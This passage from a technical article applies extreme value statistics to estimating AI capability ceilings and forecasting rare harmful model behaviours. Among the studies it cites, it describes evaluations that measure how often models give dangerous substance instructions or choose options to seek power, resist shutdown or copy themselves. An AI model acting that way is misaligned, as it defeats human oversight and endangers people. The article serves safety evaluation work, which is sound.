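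Moment estimates can also fall below the best score. Henriques-Rodrigues and her co-authors replaced any such estimate with the best score. In simulated samples of 100 to 5,000 observations, they still found the endpoint estimates "quite erratic". They applied the same rule to six athletic events, and the estimated limit for the 60-metre hurdles and the long jump was the best mark in the data. An evaluator who reports such an estimate as a ceiling is reporting the highest score in the sample.

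**The general endpoint estimator** of Fraga Alves and Neves avoids estimating ξ. It adds to the best score a weighted average of the gaps between u and the k scores from u downwards:

X₁ + Σ aᵢ(X₍k+1₎ − X₍k+1+i₎), for i from 0 to k − 1

Here u is the score X₍k+1₎, and the weights aᵢ = ln((k + i + 1)/(k + i))/ln 2 add up to 1. Since no gap is negative, the estimate cannot fall below the best score.

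It also covers finite endpoints in the Gumbel class, where ξ is zero and the formula u − σ/ξ would divide by zero. For example, the chance of scoring within a distance d of the endpoint might shrink like e^(−1/d). Scores near such an endpoint are so rare that the tail looks unbounded on the scale of the exceedances. As the sample grows, the estimator still approaches the true endpoint if it is finite, but goes to infinity if ξ is positive.

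Convergence can be slow, though. In the running example, the general estimate is 0.760, while the fitted endpoint is 0.80. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário show that, for ξ between −1/2 and 0, the general estimate's errors follow a skewed Weibull distribution instead of a bell curve. They derive an approximate upper confidence bound from this, but it again depends on ξ. In the running example, the 95% bound is 0.83 with ξ = −0.25 and 1.09 with ξ = −0.10, which is also consistent with the data.

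Grading noise needs a separate correction. *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (Gruisen, 2017) describes an estimator for observations with normally distributed errors of standard deviation s. It subtracts s√(2 ln n), roughly the largest error in n observations, from the sample maximum. In a simulation of 100 samples of 5,000 observations, with a true endpoint of 4 and s = 2, the corrected estimate was 3.75, while the ordinary estimators were far too high.

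In the earlier example of grading noise around a true score of 0.60, this correction lowers the highest score from about 0.67 to 0.59. The method relies on errors of the same size at every score, so it cannot remove an occasional false pass.

### Ultimate records in athletics

Some endpoint estimates can be checked against later athletic records. In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006), Einmahl and Magnus estimated the best possible performance in 28 events from athletes' personal bests. For the men's marathon, they used data from 1,546 runners and concluded that nobody could improve the record by more than 49 seconds, according to a press release from Tilburg University. The record was then 2:04:55, so their estimated limit was 2:04:06. By 2014 the record was 2:02:57, 69 seconds faster than that limit.

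Gruisen repeated the analysis in 2017 with 2,223 men. The estimated shape rose from −0.27 to −0.17, and the estimated limit became 1:59:55, with a 95% interval from 1:57:00 to 2:02:09. On April 26, 2026, Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30 (Monash Lens, *Kenya’s Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*), and Yomif Kejelcha finished in 1:59:41 (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Lowering the marathon mark*). Both men beat the second estimate too, although their times are inside its interval.

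More data did not always improve the estimate. For the women's marathon, Einmahl and Magnus put the limit at 2:06:35, and Gruisen put it at 2:15:17, eight seconds below the record at the time. Gruisen's interval ran from 2:12:57 to 2:17:38, so it included limits slower than a time already run. In 2023 Tigst Assefa ran 2:11:53, faster than any limit in that interval, so the older and looser estimate has held up better.

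The press release also described two javelin records as apparently unbeatable. One was Osleidys Menéndez's 71.70 metres from 2005. Barbora Špotáková beat that record in 2008 with 72.28 metres, which was still within the 72.50 metres that Einmahl and Magnus had estimated as the limit.

The first estimate of the fastest possible time in the men's 100 metres was 9.29 seconds, which was probably too fast. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (2009) revised the limit to 9.51 seconds. Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, put it at 9.56, with a 95% lower bound of 9.49. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58. Einmahl and He treat their point estimate as a 50% bound, so a sprinter could well run faster than 9.56.

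Einmahl and He's method resembles the pooled analysis of eight scaffolds. They gave each sprinter a separate distribution with its own endpoint, and defined the ultimate record as the best of those endpoints. They used 25,244 times from 5,618 men, with up to five annual bests per man. Fast times clustered heavily within athletes, so a sprinter with one time in the fastest group was more likely than others to have another. This would not have happened if all the athletes had shared one distribution. Allowing for the clustering reduced the estimated variance by about 35%.

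Evaluators cannot assume the same reduction, because the theory behind it requires a growing number of athletes with only a few recorded times each, while the running example has eight scaffolds with 250 attempts each. The comparison still supports the idea that a single endpoint can describe a mixture, provided the mixture as a whole has a regular tail.

Einmahl and Magnus stated that each limit they estimated held only "given today's knowledge, material (shoes, suits, equipment), and drugs laws," so a marathon run faster than the limit in better shoes would not refute their estimate. But without knowing how much the shoes contributed, it is unclear whether they explain the faster time or the estimate was wrong. The same ambiguity arises when a new scaffold scores above an endpoint estimated from older scaffolds. A fair test of that endpoint needs new attempts with the original mix of scaffolds.

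### The dispute over human lifespan

Researchers have also fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the ages at death of very old people. *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, 2020) cites a 2019 Dutch study that concluded "there indeed is a finite upper limit to the lifespan" and an earlier Japanese study that put the limit at 123 years. Jeanne Calment, the oldest person with a validated age, died at 122.

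Rootzén and Zholud took the opposite view in *Human life is unlimited – but short* (2017). They found no sign that the risk of death keeps rising after age 110, which points to a shape near zero and no endpoint. In *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (2018), Milholland, Dong and Vijg replied that several other extreme value analyses contradicted this result. They added that the disagreement made little practical difference, because the chance of living far beyond 120 acts as a limit whether it is zero or "merely astronomically small".

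The two sides nearly agree on that last point. Belzile and his co-authors estimate that a person who has reached 110 has about a 50% chance of surviving each further year. The chance of surviving the twenty years to 130 would then be about one in a million. So even if a distribution has no endpoint, a very high value can be improbable in any realistic number of tries. This gives evaluators a reason to forecast the best score from a stated number of attempts as well as the endpoint.

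Belzile and his co-authors also explain how an analysis can find a limit that may not exist. The risk of death rises steeply up to about age 105 and then seems to level off. A generalized Pareto curve fitted to deaths from the mid-nineties onwards mostly reflects the steep part, so the estimated shape parameter is negative, which implies a finite endpoint. In the Dutch data, the estimate increased steadily as they raised the threshold from 98 years. They also criticise the Dutch study for grouping people by year of death, which gave too much weight to the younger ones because the number of very old people was growing.

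The same effect occurs with the normal distribution, which has no endpoint and a limiting shape of zero. At its 0.95 quantile, the level of the threshold in the running example, the best local approximation has a shape of about −0.20. That approximation has an endpoint about four standard deviations above the mean. A fitted shape of −0.25 is therefore weaker evidence of a real limit than it appears.

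When Belzile and his co-authors combined data from several countries, the estimated limit depended heavily on the starting age:

| Deaths above age | Estimated limit, in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | About 135 | 131 to 143 |
| 108 | About 147 | 133 to over 180 |
| 110 | Above 180, if finite | 131 to no apparent limit |

The lowest threshold includes by far the most deaths and gives the narrowest interval. But that interval measures only sampling error, and it assumes that one curve describes every age from 105 upwards. The estimate rises from row to row, which suggests that the assumption is wrong.

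## Checking whether the tail fit can support a ceiling

The interval around the lifespan limit was narrow at the lowest threshold because it was calculated as if the fitted curve were correct. Evaluators need to test the curve before they report an endpoint. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, chose a set of tests before the main runs and then applied them to scores from language models. Zhou wanted to know whether tail shape distinguishes two models with similar average scores, but most of the tests can also be used to check a single endpoint estimate.

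### Five gates

Zhou gave four open-weight models 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model into toxic language. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, and the Detoxify classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The same statistics apply even though a high score is bad here.

Zhou compared the tail shapes of two models only if the pair passed five checks. The tolerances in the first two rows are on the logit scale (explained below), which stretches the 0-to-1 scale.

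| Gate | Requirement | Use for a single endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Similar averages | The 95% interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 | None |
| Similar worst tenths | The same for the average of the highest tenth of scores, within ±0.20 | None |
| Enough data | At least 500 exceedances per model | Yes, with a number suited to the endpoint |
| Good fit | A p-value above 0.05 on the Anderson–Darling test | Yes |
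| Stability | The shape changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves 0.02 up or down in quantile terms | Yes, with a tolerance suited to the sample size |

The first two gates only make comparisons between models fair, so an evaluator with one system can skip them. The Anderson–Darling test measures the gap between the fitted curve and the observed scores, with extra weight on the tails. A pair that passed all five gates also needed non-overlapping intervals for the two shapes and a difference between the shapes above 0.10. No pair met all these requirements, so Zhou dropped the hypothesis. Three results had looked like discoveries until one of the last three gates ruled them out.

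### How many exceedances are enough

The first false positive came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou added random noise to the numerical form of the input to one model, Qwen2.5-3B. The estimated shape rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount. The Anderson–Darling test detected no problem, with p-values of 0.61 or more. With 30,000 prompts, the two shapes were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

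The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, the same number as the running example. With that many, the standard error of the difference between two shape estimates is about 0.26, so a gap of 0.28 could easily arise by chance. A goodness-of-fit test can't reveal this problem, because many different curves fit so few points well.

Zhou's sample-size formula follows from the standard error of the shape, (1 + ξ)/√n. To detect a true difference Δξ between two models with similar shapes, each model needs

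n ≥ 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)²

exceedances. Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ξ near zero, the formula reduces to about 15.7/(Δξ)².

| Difference in shape | Exceedances per model | Prompts, if 5% exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

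These numbers are minimums. In simulations with roughly 1,500 exceedances, Zhou's full pass rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The difference had to be about 0.15 for the rule to detect it 80% of the time.

An evaluator with one system compares its shape with zero, a fixed number, so the factor of 2 disappears. Detecting a shape of −0.25 then takes about 70 exceedances, and detecting −0.10 takes about 640. By this standard, the running example has enough data to show that the fitted tail bends towards an endpoint. Locating the endpoint takes much more data. The large-sample formula for the endpoint's standard error implies that a 95% interval of ±0.02 around 0.80 would take about 1,700 exceedances, or about 35,000 attempts.

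### Scores piled up against the top of the scale

The second false positive arose from the 0-to-1 scale. With the threshold at the 0.95 quantile, Zhou estimated shapes between 0.91 and 1.21 for the four models. A positive shape implies that scores have no upper limit, yet no Detoxify score can exceed 1. The fit failed the Anderson–Darling test for three of the models. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold to the 0.99 quantile changed the estimated shape from 1.21 to −1.01.

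Most continuations scored close to zero (Qwen's averaged about 0.003), while a few scored almost 1. The long stretch between them looks like a heavy tail when the threshold is low, but when it is high, the main feature is the cluster of scores near 1. Of Mistral-Nemo's exceedances, 14% were above 0.9 and 9% were above 0.95. Zhou argues that such a cluster pushes the shape estimate towards −1, the value for a uniform distribution, which stops abruptly at its endpoint.

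In a capability test, a cap on scores would produce a very precise ceiling that reflects only the scoring. If a broken checkpoint in a simulated attack caps every run at 0.90, strong runs will cluster there and the fitted endpoint will be about 0.90. Evaluators who find a shape parameter near −1 should read the top transcripts to see what stopped those runs.

### What the logit transform does to a ceiling

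To fix this, Zhou replaced each score x with its logit, y = ln(x/(1 − x)). A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2 and 0.99 becomes about 4.6, so the transform spreads out scores near 1. After the transform, all four models passed the Anderson–Darling test at the 0.99 quantile.

The transform also distinguishes a ceiling at the top of the scale from a ceiling below it. Suppose the endpoint is x* and, for x just below x*, the chance of scoring above x is about C(x* − x)^α, where C is a constant and α = −1/ξ.

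If x* = 1, the remaining distance is 1 − x = 1/(1 + e^y), which is close to e^(−y) when y is large. The chance of exceeding y is then about Ce^(−αy), an exponential tail with a shape of zero and no endpoint. The transform has therefore moved the ceiling to infinity.

If x* is below 1, the logit curve is almost straight near x*, so the transform just multiplies small distances from the endpoint by roughly the slope there, 1/(x*(1 − x*)). The power α and the shape stay the same. The endpoint moves to ln(x*/(1 − x*)), which is finite.

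A clearly negative shape on the logit scale is therefore evidence of a ceiling below the maximum score. A refit on this scale also cannot put the ceiling above 1, whereas the interval for the running example on the original scale ran up to about 1.5. A score of exactly 1 has no finite logit, but a correctly graded perfect score already shows that the ceiling is the maximum score.

Both results describe scores very close to the endpoint, and real thresholds are lower. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, give a way to calculate what happens there. They use the reciprocal hazard, h(x) = (1 − F(x))/f(x), where f is the density of the scores. Its slope at a threshold approximates the shape of the tail there. They worked out the effect of power transforms, and the same calculation for the logit gives

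shape on the logit scale = ξ + h(x)(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x))

In the running example, h(0.60) is the fitted scale, 0.05, so the shape at the threshold changes from −0.25 to about −0.21. A refit to all hundred exceedances gives a shape of about −0.20 and, converted back to a score, an endpoint of 0.81, which is very close to the original estimate. A logit shape of zero, which would allow scores up to 1, lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.8. This is just under the 95% limit of 1.92, so the evaluators cannot exclude a shape of zero at that level.

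Wadsworth and her co-authors show that the choice of scale can change whether a fit implies a finite limit. They estimated a shape of −0.12 for weekly maxima of wave height in the North Sea, which implies a finite limit. When they squared the same heights, to get a quantity proportional to the force on an offshore platform, the shape was 0.11, which implies no limit. Neither 95% interval included zero. Evaluators should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, or report the endpoint on both scales.

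### Applying this to the transformed fits

Zhou's estimates on the logit scale, with the threshold at the 0.99 quantile, were:

| Model | Shape | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.004 | −0.134 to 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.055 | −0.229 to 0.047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.099 | −0.217 to −0.013 |
| Mistral-Nemo | −0.179 | −0.273 to −0.088 |

The intervals for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo exclude zero, but neither fit is good evidence that the model's toxicity scores have a ceiling below 1. An unbounded bell curve also gives negative shapes at any practical threshold, as Belzile and Davison note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (2026). If the logits followed a bell curve, a fit above the 0.99 quantile would give a shape of roughly −0.10, which is almost exactly the value for Llama-3.1-8B and lies inside the interval for Mistral-Nemo. The near-zero value for Qwen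 doesn't rule out such a ceiling either, since some distributions with a limiting shape of zero have an endpoint.

These fits also fail the minimum-data check, because one per cent of 30,000 prompts leaves about 300 exceedances per model, below Zhou's own minimum of 500.

The running example has the same weakness. If its logits followed a bell curve with a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.41, about 5% of scores would still exceed 0.60, and the log-likelihood of the hundred exceedances would be less than 0.5 below that of the original fit. But this curve has no ceiling below 1, and roughly one attempt in 40,000 would score above 0.80. A fitted logit shape can support a ceiling only if it is clearly below the bell-curve value for its threshold, which is roughly −0.15 at the 0.95 quantile. The running example's shape is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.08, so it is not clearly below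 −0.15.

### Moving the threshold

The third false positive appeared when Zhou repeated the comparison at five thresholds on the logit scale. At four of them, no pair of models passed. At the 0.97 quantile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, with non-overlapping intervals, and passed every check except the stability gate, so a study using only that threshold would have had a publishable result. Qwen's shape estimate there was 0.008, but its estimates across a wider scan of thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.168.

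A correct curve keeps its shape and endpoint at every higher threshold, so an evaluator can refit at a series of thresholds and plot the endpoint each time. If the endpoint climbs steadily, as in the lifespan data, it is a sign that the lower thresholds include scores that don't belong to the tail.

Some movement is normal, though, and Zhou chose the tolerance of 0.05 by rule of thumb. A result from 2016 that Belzile and Davison review implies that, if the curve is right, the change in shape between two thresholds has a standard deviation of about

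(1 + ξ)√(1/n₂ − 1/n₁)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of exceedances above the lower and the higher threshold. The running example would have about 140, 100 and 60 exceedances at the 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 quantiles. Even with a perfect generalized Pareto tail, it would fail Zhou's gate more than half the time. With 30,000 attempts and a shape near zero, a perfect tail would still fail at the 0.97 quantile about 30% of the time. A better tolerance is about two of these standard deviations, although with a small sample that is too loose to detect much.

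Belzile and Davison compared more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They doubt that a "correct threshold" exists, because the body of a distribution usually blends gradually into its tail. For summer rainfall in Padua, 14 of the methods chose thresholds from 13.6 to 53.1 millimetres, which gave shape estimates from 0.07 to 0.24. The resulting estimates of the daily rainfall expected once in a century were much closer together, from 108 to 125 millimetres. Uncertainty about the shape can have little effect on a forecast over a fixed period, but it affects an endpoint estimate much more.

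They also warn that the standard tables for the Anderson–Darling test apply only to unrounded data. An evaluator whose rubric gives scores in steps of 0.05 should instead compute the p-value from simulated scores rounded the same way.

A poor fit can be a sign that the highest scores come from different kinds of output. Zhou also scored the same continuations by how improbable they were under another language model. This scale has no upper limit, but the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit the scores at any threshold tested. The highest scores came from stray computer code, website boilerplate and leftover formatting, not from more extreme versions of ordinary text. In a capability test, the top attempts might similarly mix honest solutions with shortcuts, and one curve will not describe both.

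### Predicting later attempts from earlier ones

All these checks concern scores the evaluators used in the fit, whereas a ceiling is a claim about scores beyond them. As Engelke and colleagues point out, regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee there rests on assumptions. The nearest substitute for a direct test is a backtest, in which the evaluators fit the tail to early attempts, predict the maximum of later ones, and compare the prediction with the actual maximum.

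In the running example, they could fit the first 1,000 attempts and predict the best of the other 1,000, provided they shuffled the scaffolds. If the early fit has the same scale and shape as the full one, the predicted maximum has a median of 0.73 and a 95% range of 0.70 to 0.77. An exponential tail, which has no endpoint, gives a range of 0.70 to 0.90 with the same average exceedance. A later maximum of 0.74 would be consistent with both ranges, so one backtest on one task provides little evidence about whether a ceiling exists.

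Backtests are more useful over many tasks. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated large sets of requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they measured the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To make each forecast, they transformed the sample's probabilities, fitted a straight line to the ten highest and extended the line.

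The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Another method, fitting a bell curve to all the transformed scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a safety claim, so evaluators should report their frequency separately. The forecasts do not test for a ceiling, because the straight-line method assumes a tail shape of zero on the transformed scale.

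*Estimating Tail Risks* reports a reliable forecast over a shorter extrapolation, using 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) used a tail fit to extrapolate much further in image search, where adding unrelated images makes the right one harder to find. From a random 5% of up to 100 million unrelated images, it predicted search accuracy on the full collection with an average error of 0.005. Simply counting the sampled images that outranked the right one gave accuracy estimates that were 0.037 to 0.068 too high. But the target was an average over many searches, in which individual errors partly cancel, and this doesn't happen when estimating a single maximum.

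Evaluators can also use held-back scores to choose between rival tail models. *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* (2020) combines cross-validation with a quantile score, which penalises misses unequally. For a forecast of the 0.99 quantile, the penalty per point is 99 times as large when a result is above the forecast as when it is below. But a good score supports a model only over the range of extrapolation tested. No backtest can check an estimated endpoint, because an endpoint is a forecast for an unlimited number of attempts.

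### Betting against the extrapolation

If evaluators have too few attempts to hold many back, they can test the extrapolation within the highest scores. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2025) develops such a test for a forecasting competition. Entrants saw four runs of a climate model and had to estimate how often three kinds of extreme rainfall occurred in fifty runs. Two of the three kinds never occurred in the four runs they saw.

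The test is a game played upwards through the top K observations, from the Kth highest to the maximum. At each step, the fitted model supplies a simulated value for the next observation, and an imaginary gambler bets on whether it will be too high or too low. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each round multiplies it by

1 + (γ − ½)(simulated value − observed value)

γ lies between 0 and 1. It is above ½ when the gambler expects the model's predictions to be too high, and it shifts towards whichever side has been winning. If the model predicts each next value correctly on average, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one, whatever the strategy. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of this wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so a wealth of 20 rejects the model at the 5% level.

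The test is weak when K is small. If the model misses by the same amount m in the same direction every time, wealth grows by a factor of at most 1 + m/2 per round. With K = 3, as in the competition, errors of 0.5 at most roughly double it. In the running example, suppose the evaluators use the top five scores and measure errors in units of the fitted scale, 0.05. Wealth would reach 20 only if the model missed all five scores by about 0.08 in the same direction, which is more than the whole estimated headroom of 0.06.

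De Vilmarest and Wintenberger used the gambler's final wealth mainly to choose a threshold, preferring the one that gave the least profit. For one kind of rainfall, they set this betting score aside and chose a higher threshold because a plot of fitted against observed values looked better there. They forecast 0.12 events per run, but the true figure was 0.24. The two thresholds with the best betting scores would have given 0.22 and 0.26. They later explained that such plots are misleading for the largest values, because the largest value in a sample tends to lie above the quantile it represents. They won the competition, but they acknowledge that the betting score depends heavily on K and that they tested the model on the data used to fit it.

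### What a failed check permits

If the check fails, the evaluators cannot defend the endpoint from this fit, but the system may still have a ceiling, and that ceiling may be low. Zhou treats the negative result in the same way. Only one pair of models was similar enough to compare, and its difference of 0.095 fell just short of the required 0.10, so the comparison did not detect a difference, but it also did not show that none exists.

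The right response depends on which check fails. If too few scores exceed the threshold, the evaluators need more attempts. If many scores sit at one value, they should inspect the grader. A poor fit may improve once they separate different kinds of attempt. If the estimated endpoint rises with the threshold, they can try a higher threshold or stop estimating an endpoint. A failed backtest may mean that the fitted tail is wrong or that later attempts differed from earlier ones, and counting record scores can help to distinguish the two. Zhou changed both the scale and the threshold after a failure, and concedes that the same steps could manufacture a positive result in another data set. Evaluators who change either after a failure should therefore repeat the test on fresh attempts.

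If nothing helps, evaluators can still use the 0.15% upper limit on the chance that a new attempt beats the best score, which doesn't require a tail model.

Passing every check would make the endpoint credible only for the eight scaffolds in the running example, because all the exceedances, held-back scores and bets come from them. The evaluators could fit the tail to scores from seven scaffolds and predict the eighth's, but that would only show how well the fit extends to another scaffold the same team thought of. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and note that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

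## Forecasting the best of a stated number of further attempts

A safety case usually concerns people with a finite budget, so it may be enough to know what the best score would be with ten times as many attempts of the same kind. The fitted tail can give a much less uncertain estimate of that score than of the endpoint.

### Return levels

The return level for m attempts is the score that one attempt in m passes on average, just as a river passes its hundred-year flood level once a century on average. To pass a score x, an attempt must first pass the threshold u, which a share p of attempts do, and then exceed u by at least x − u. With the generalized Pareto fit for the second step,

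P(X > x) = p(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to 1/m and raising both sides to the power −ξ, after dividing by p, gives 1 + ξ(x − u)/σ = (mp)^ξ. The return level is therefore

x = u + (σ/ξ)((mp)^ξ − 1)

In the running example p is 0.05, so 20,000 attempts should produce 1,000 scores above 0.60. Since 1,000^(−0.25) is about 0.178, the return level is 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.822, or about 0.76. The best of the first 2,000 scores was 0.742, so ten times as many attempts should raise the best score by only about 0.02.

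The actual best score also depends on luck. If the fitted curve is exactly right, the best of 20,000 fresh attempts has a median of 0.77 and a 95% range of 0.75 to 0.79. The same curve gives the chance of passing a danger threshold within a given number of attempts. For a threshold of 0.78, the chance of passing at least once is about 1% in 2,000 attempts and about 10% in 20,000.

### Why the endpoint is harder to pin down

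The next table varies the shape and keeps the scale at 0.05.

| Shape ξ | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| −0.25 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| −0.10 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The forecasts for one attempt in 20,000 differ by 0.13, and the endpoints differ by almost three times as much. With a shape of −0.25, going from 2,000 to 20,000 attempts raises the return level by 0.028, and each further tenfold increase in attempts adds 56% as much as the one before. With a shape of −0.10, the first tenfold increase adds 0.065, and each later one adds 79% as much as the one before. The endpoints differ more because they include all of these gains, while a forecast for ten times as many attempts includes only the first. A small change in the ratio between successive gains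 makes a large change in their sum.

Keeping σ fixed is as crude here as it was for the endpoint. Profile likelihood gives an upper 95% limit of about 0.85 for the one-in-20,000 level and roughly 1.5 for the endpoint.

The forecast also depends less on the choice of model than the ceiling estimate does. The bell curve on the logit scale fits the hundred highest scores almost as well and has no ceiling below 1, but it puts the one-in-20,000 level at 0.79, close to the other model's 0.76. Evaluators can therefore give a useful forecast even if they can't tell which model is right.

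Storm data show the same pattern. *Modelling non-stationary extremes of storm severity* (2020) finds that three estimates of the largest possible storm waves agree less well than estimates of the return level, which is the level expected once in a given number of years. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) finds that return levels also become more uncertain as the period gets longer, mainly because the tail's shape is hard to estimate. Adding prior information about the shape narrowed the interval for the 10,000-year sea level by 2.5 metres. Evaluators could similarly use tail fits from related tasks as prior information, provided those tasks have similar tails.

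When there are few exceedances, *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) recommends a parametric bootstrap for the interval. The evaluator simulates many sets of a hundred exceedances from the fitted curve, refits the curve to each set and recalculates the return level. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The upper end matters most for a safety claim because an extrapolated quantile can fall below the true one, as *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns.

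### Forecasting the riskiest of many queries

Jones and colleagues apply this reasoning to a developer who can test hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing a model that will receive billions. A single answer either shows an unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so if every test passes, there is nothing to extrapolate from. They therefore score each query by its elicitation probability, the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows the behaviour. A query that produces harmful instructions once in 10,000 samples has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, but a tester who samples one answer will almost certainly see a harmless one.

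These probabilities span many orders of magnitude and cannot exceed 1. Jones and colleagues convert each probability q into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

which rises with q and has no upper limit. They assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. One query in n passes the score at which that share is 1/n, so the forecast is

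ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

This is the return level for a tail shape of zero, where the general formula becomes u + σ ln(mp), with σ = −1/a. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the evaluation.

In terms of the original probabilities, −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 20 for the riskiest query in a hundred and 14 for the riskiest in a thousand. Each tenfold increase then multiplies it by 0.7, so it falls to about 6.9 for 100,000 queries. The corresponding probabilities are about 2 in a billion for 100 queries, 8 in 10 million for 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 for 100,000. A thousand queries that all look safe can therefore indicate a real risk at a larger scale. But because the line is straight, the forecast probability approaches 1 as n grows.

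The researchers tested for misuse and misaligned actions. The misuse tests used the requests about dangerous substances described earlier, which a language model wrote, 100,000 for each of 19 topics. The researchers usually measured the probability of one specified answer or of a key word in it. For misaligned actions, they generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

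They forecast the highest elicitation probability, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one answer in a deployment shows the behaviour. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
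|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. This is large, but it mostly affects tiny probabilities, so the average absolute error was below 0.02. Increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the error for the highest misuse probability by about 0.7, but the bell-curve forecast barely improved, because most of the extra scores it used carried little information about the tail.

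A specified answer is only a proxy, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per query and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation would remain the highest. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. In the other 25% of these cases, a developer relying on the forecast would wrongly have expected the model to stay below 50%.

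They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on attack queries from a strong model or on a larger number from a cheaper one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

The method gives a single number without an interval, and that number depends on which ten queries happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in queries.

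### An outside test on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. From 44 prompts at a time, they forecast the highest probability in larger sets. For all eleven models they tested, the typical forecast was too low at some sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, and forecasts were not consistently better for larger models.

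This is a harder test than the original. The smallest evaluation in Jones and colleagues' experiments had 100 queries, and one model generated all the misuse queries on a topic from similar instructions. People's prompts are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to miss the most dangerous kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast's error to several causes:

- **Chance in the top scores.** The method assigns each high score a fixed rarity, but the true rarity varies and is greater on average. With ten points, this usually makes the forecast too high, which may help to explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time.
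- **A curved tail.** The line overshoots if scores thin out faster than it assumes and undershoots if they thin out more slowly.
- **A missing kind of query.** If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to appear later, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

If scores have a true ceiling, the line continues past it and the forecast is too high, whereas a missing kind of query makes the forecast too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 WildChat prompts instead of 44, their forecasts were too high on average for reply length, toxicity and the offensive-word measure. They think a ceiling explains this, but their checks were inconclusive. For an evaluator estimating capability, overestimation is the more cautious error. A missing kind of query corresponds to a rare but successful strategy, and overlooking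 it would make a system look safer than it is.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared error to about a third. Fine-tuning helps a developer who can retrain the system, but not an evaluator who has to assess it as it is.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

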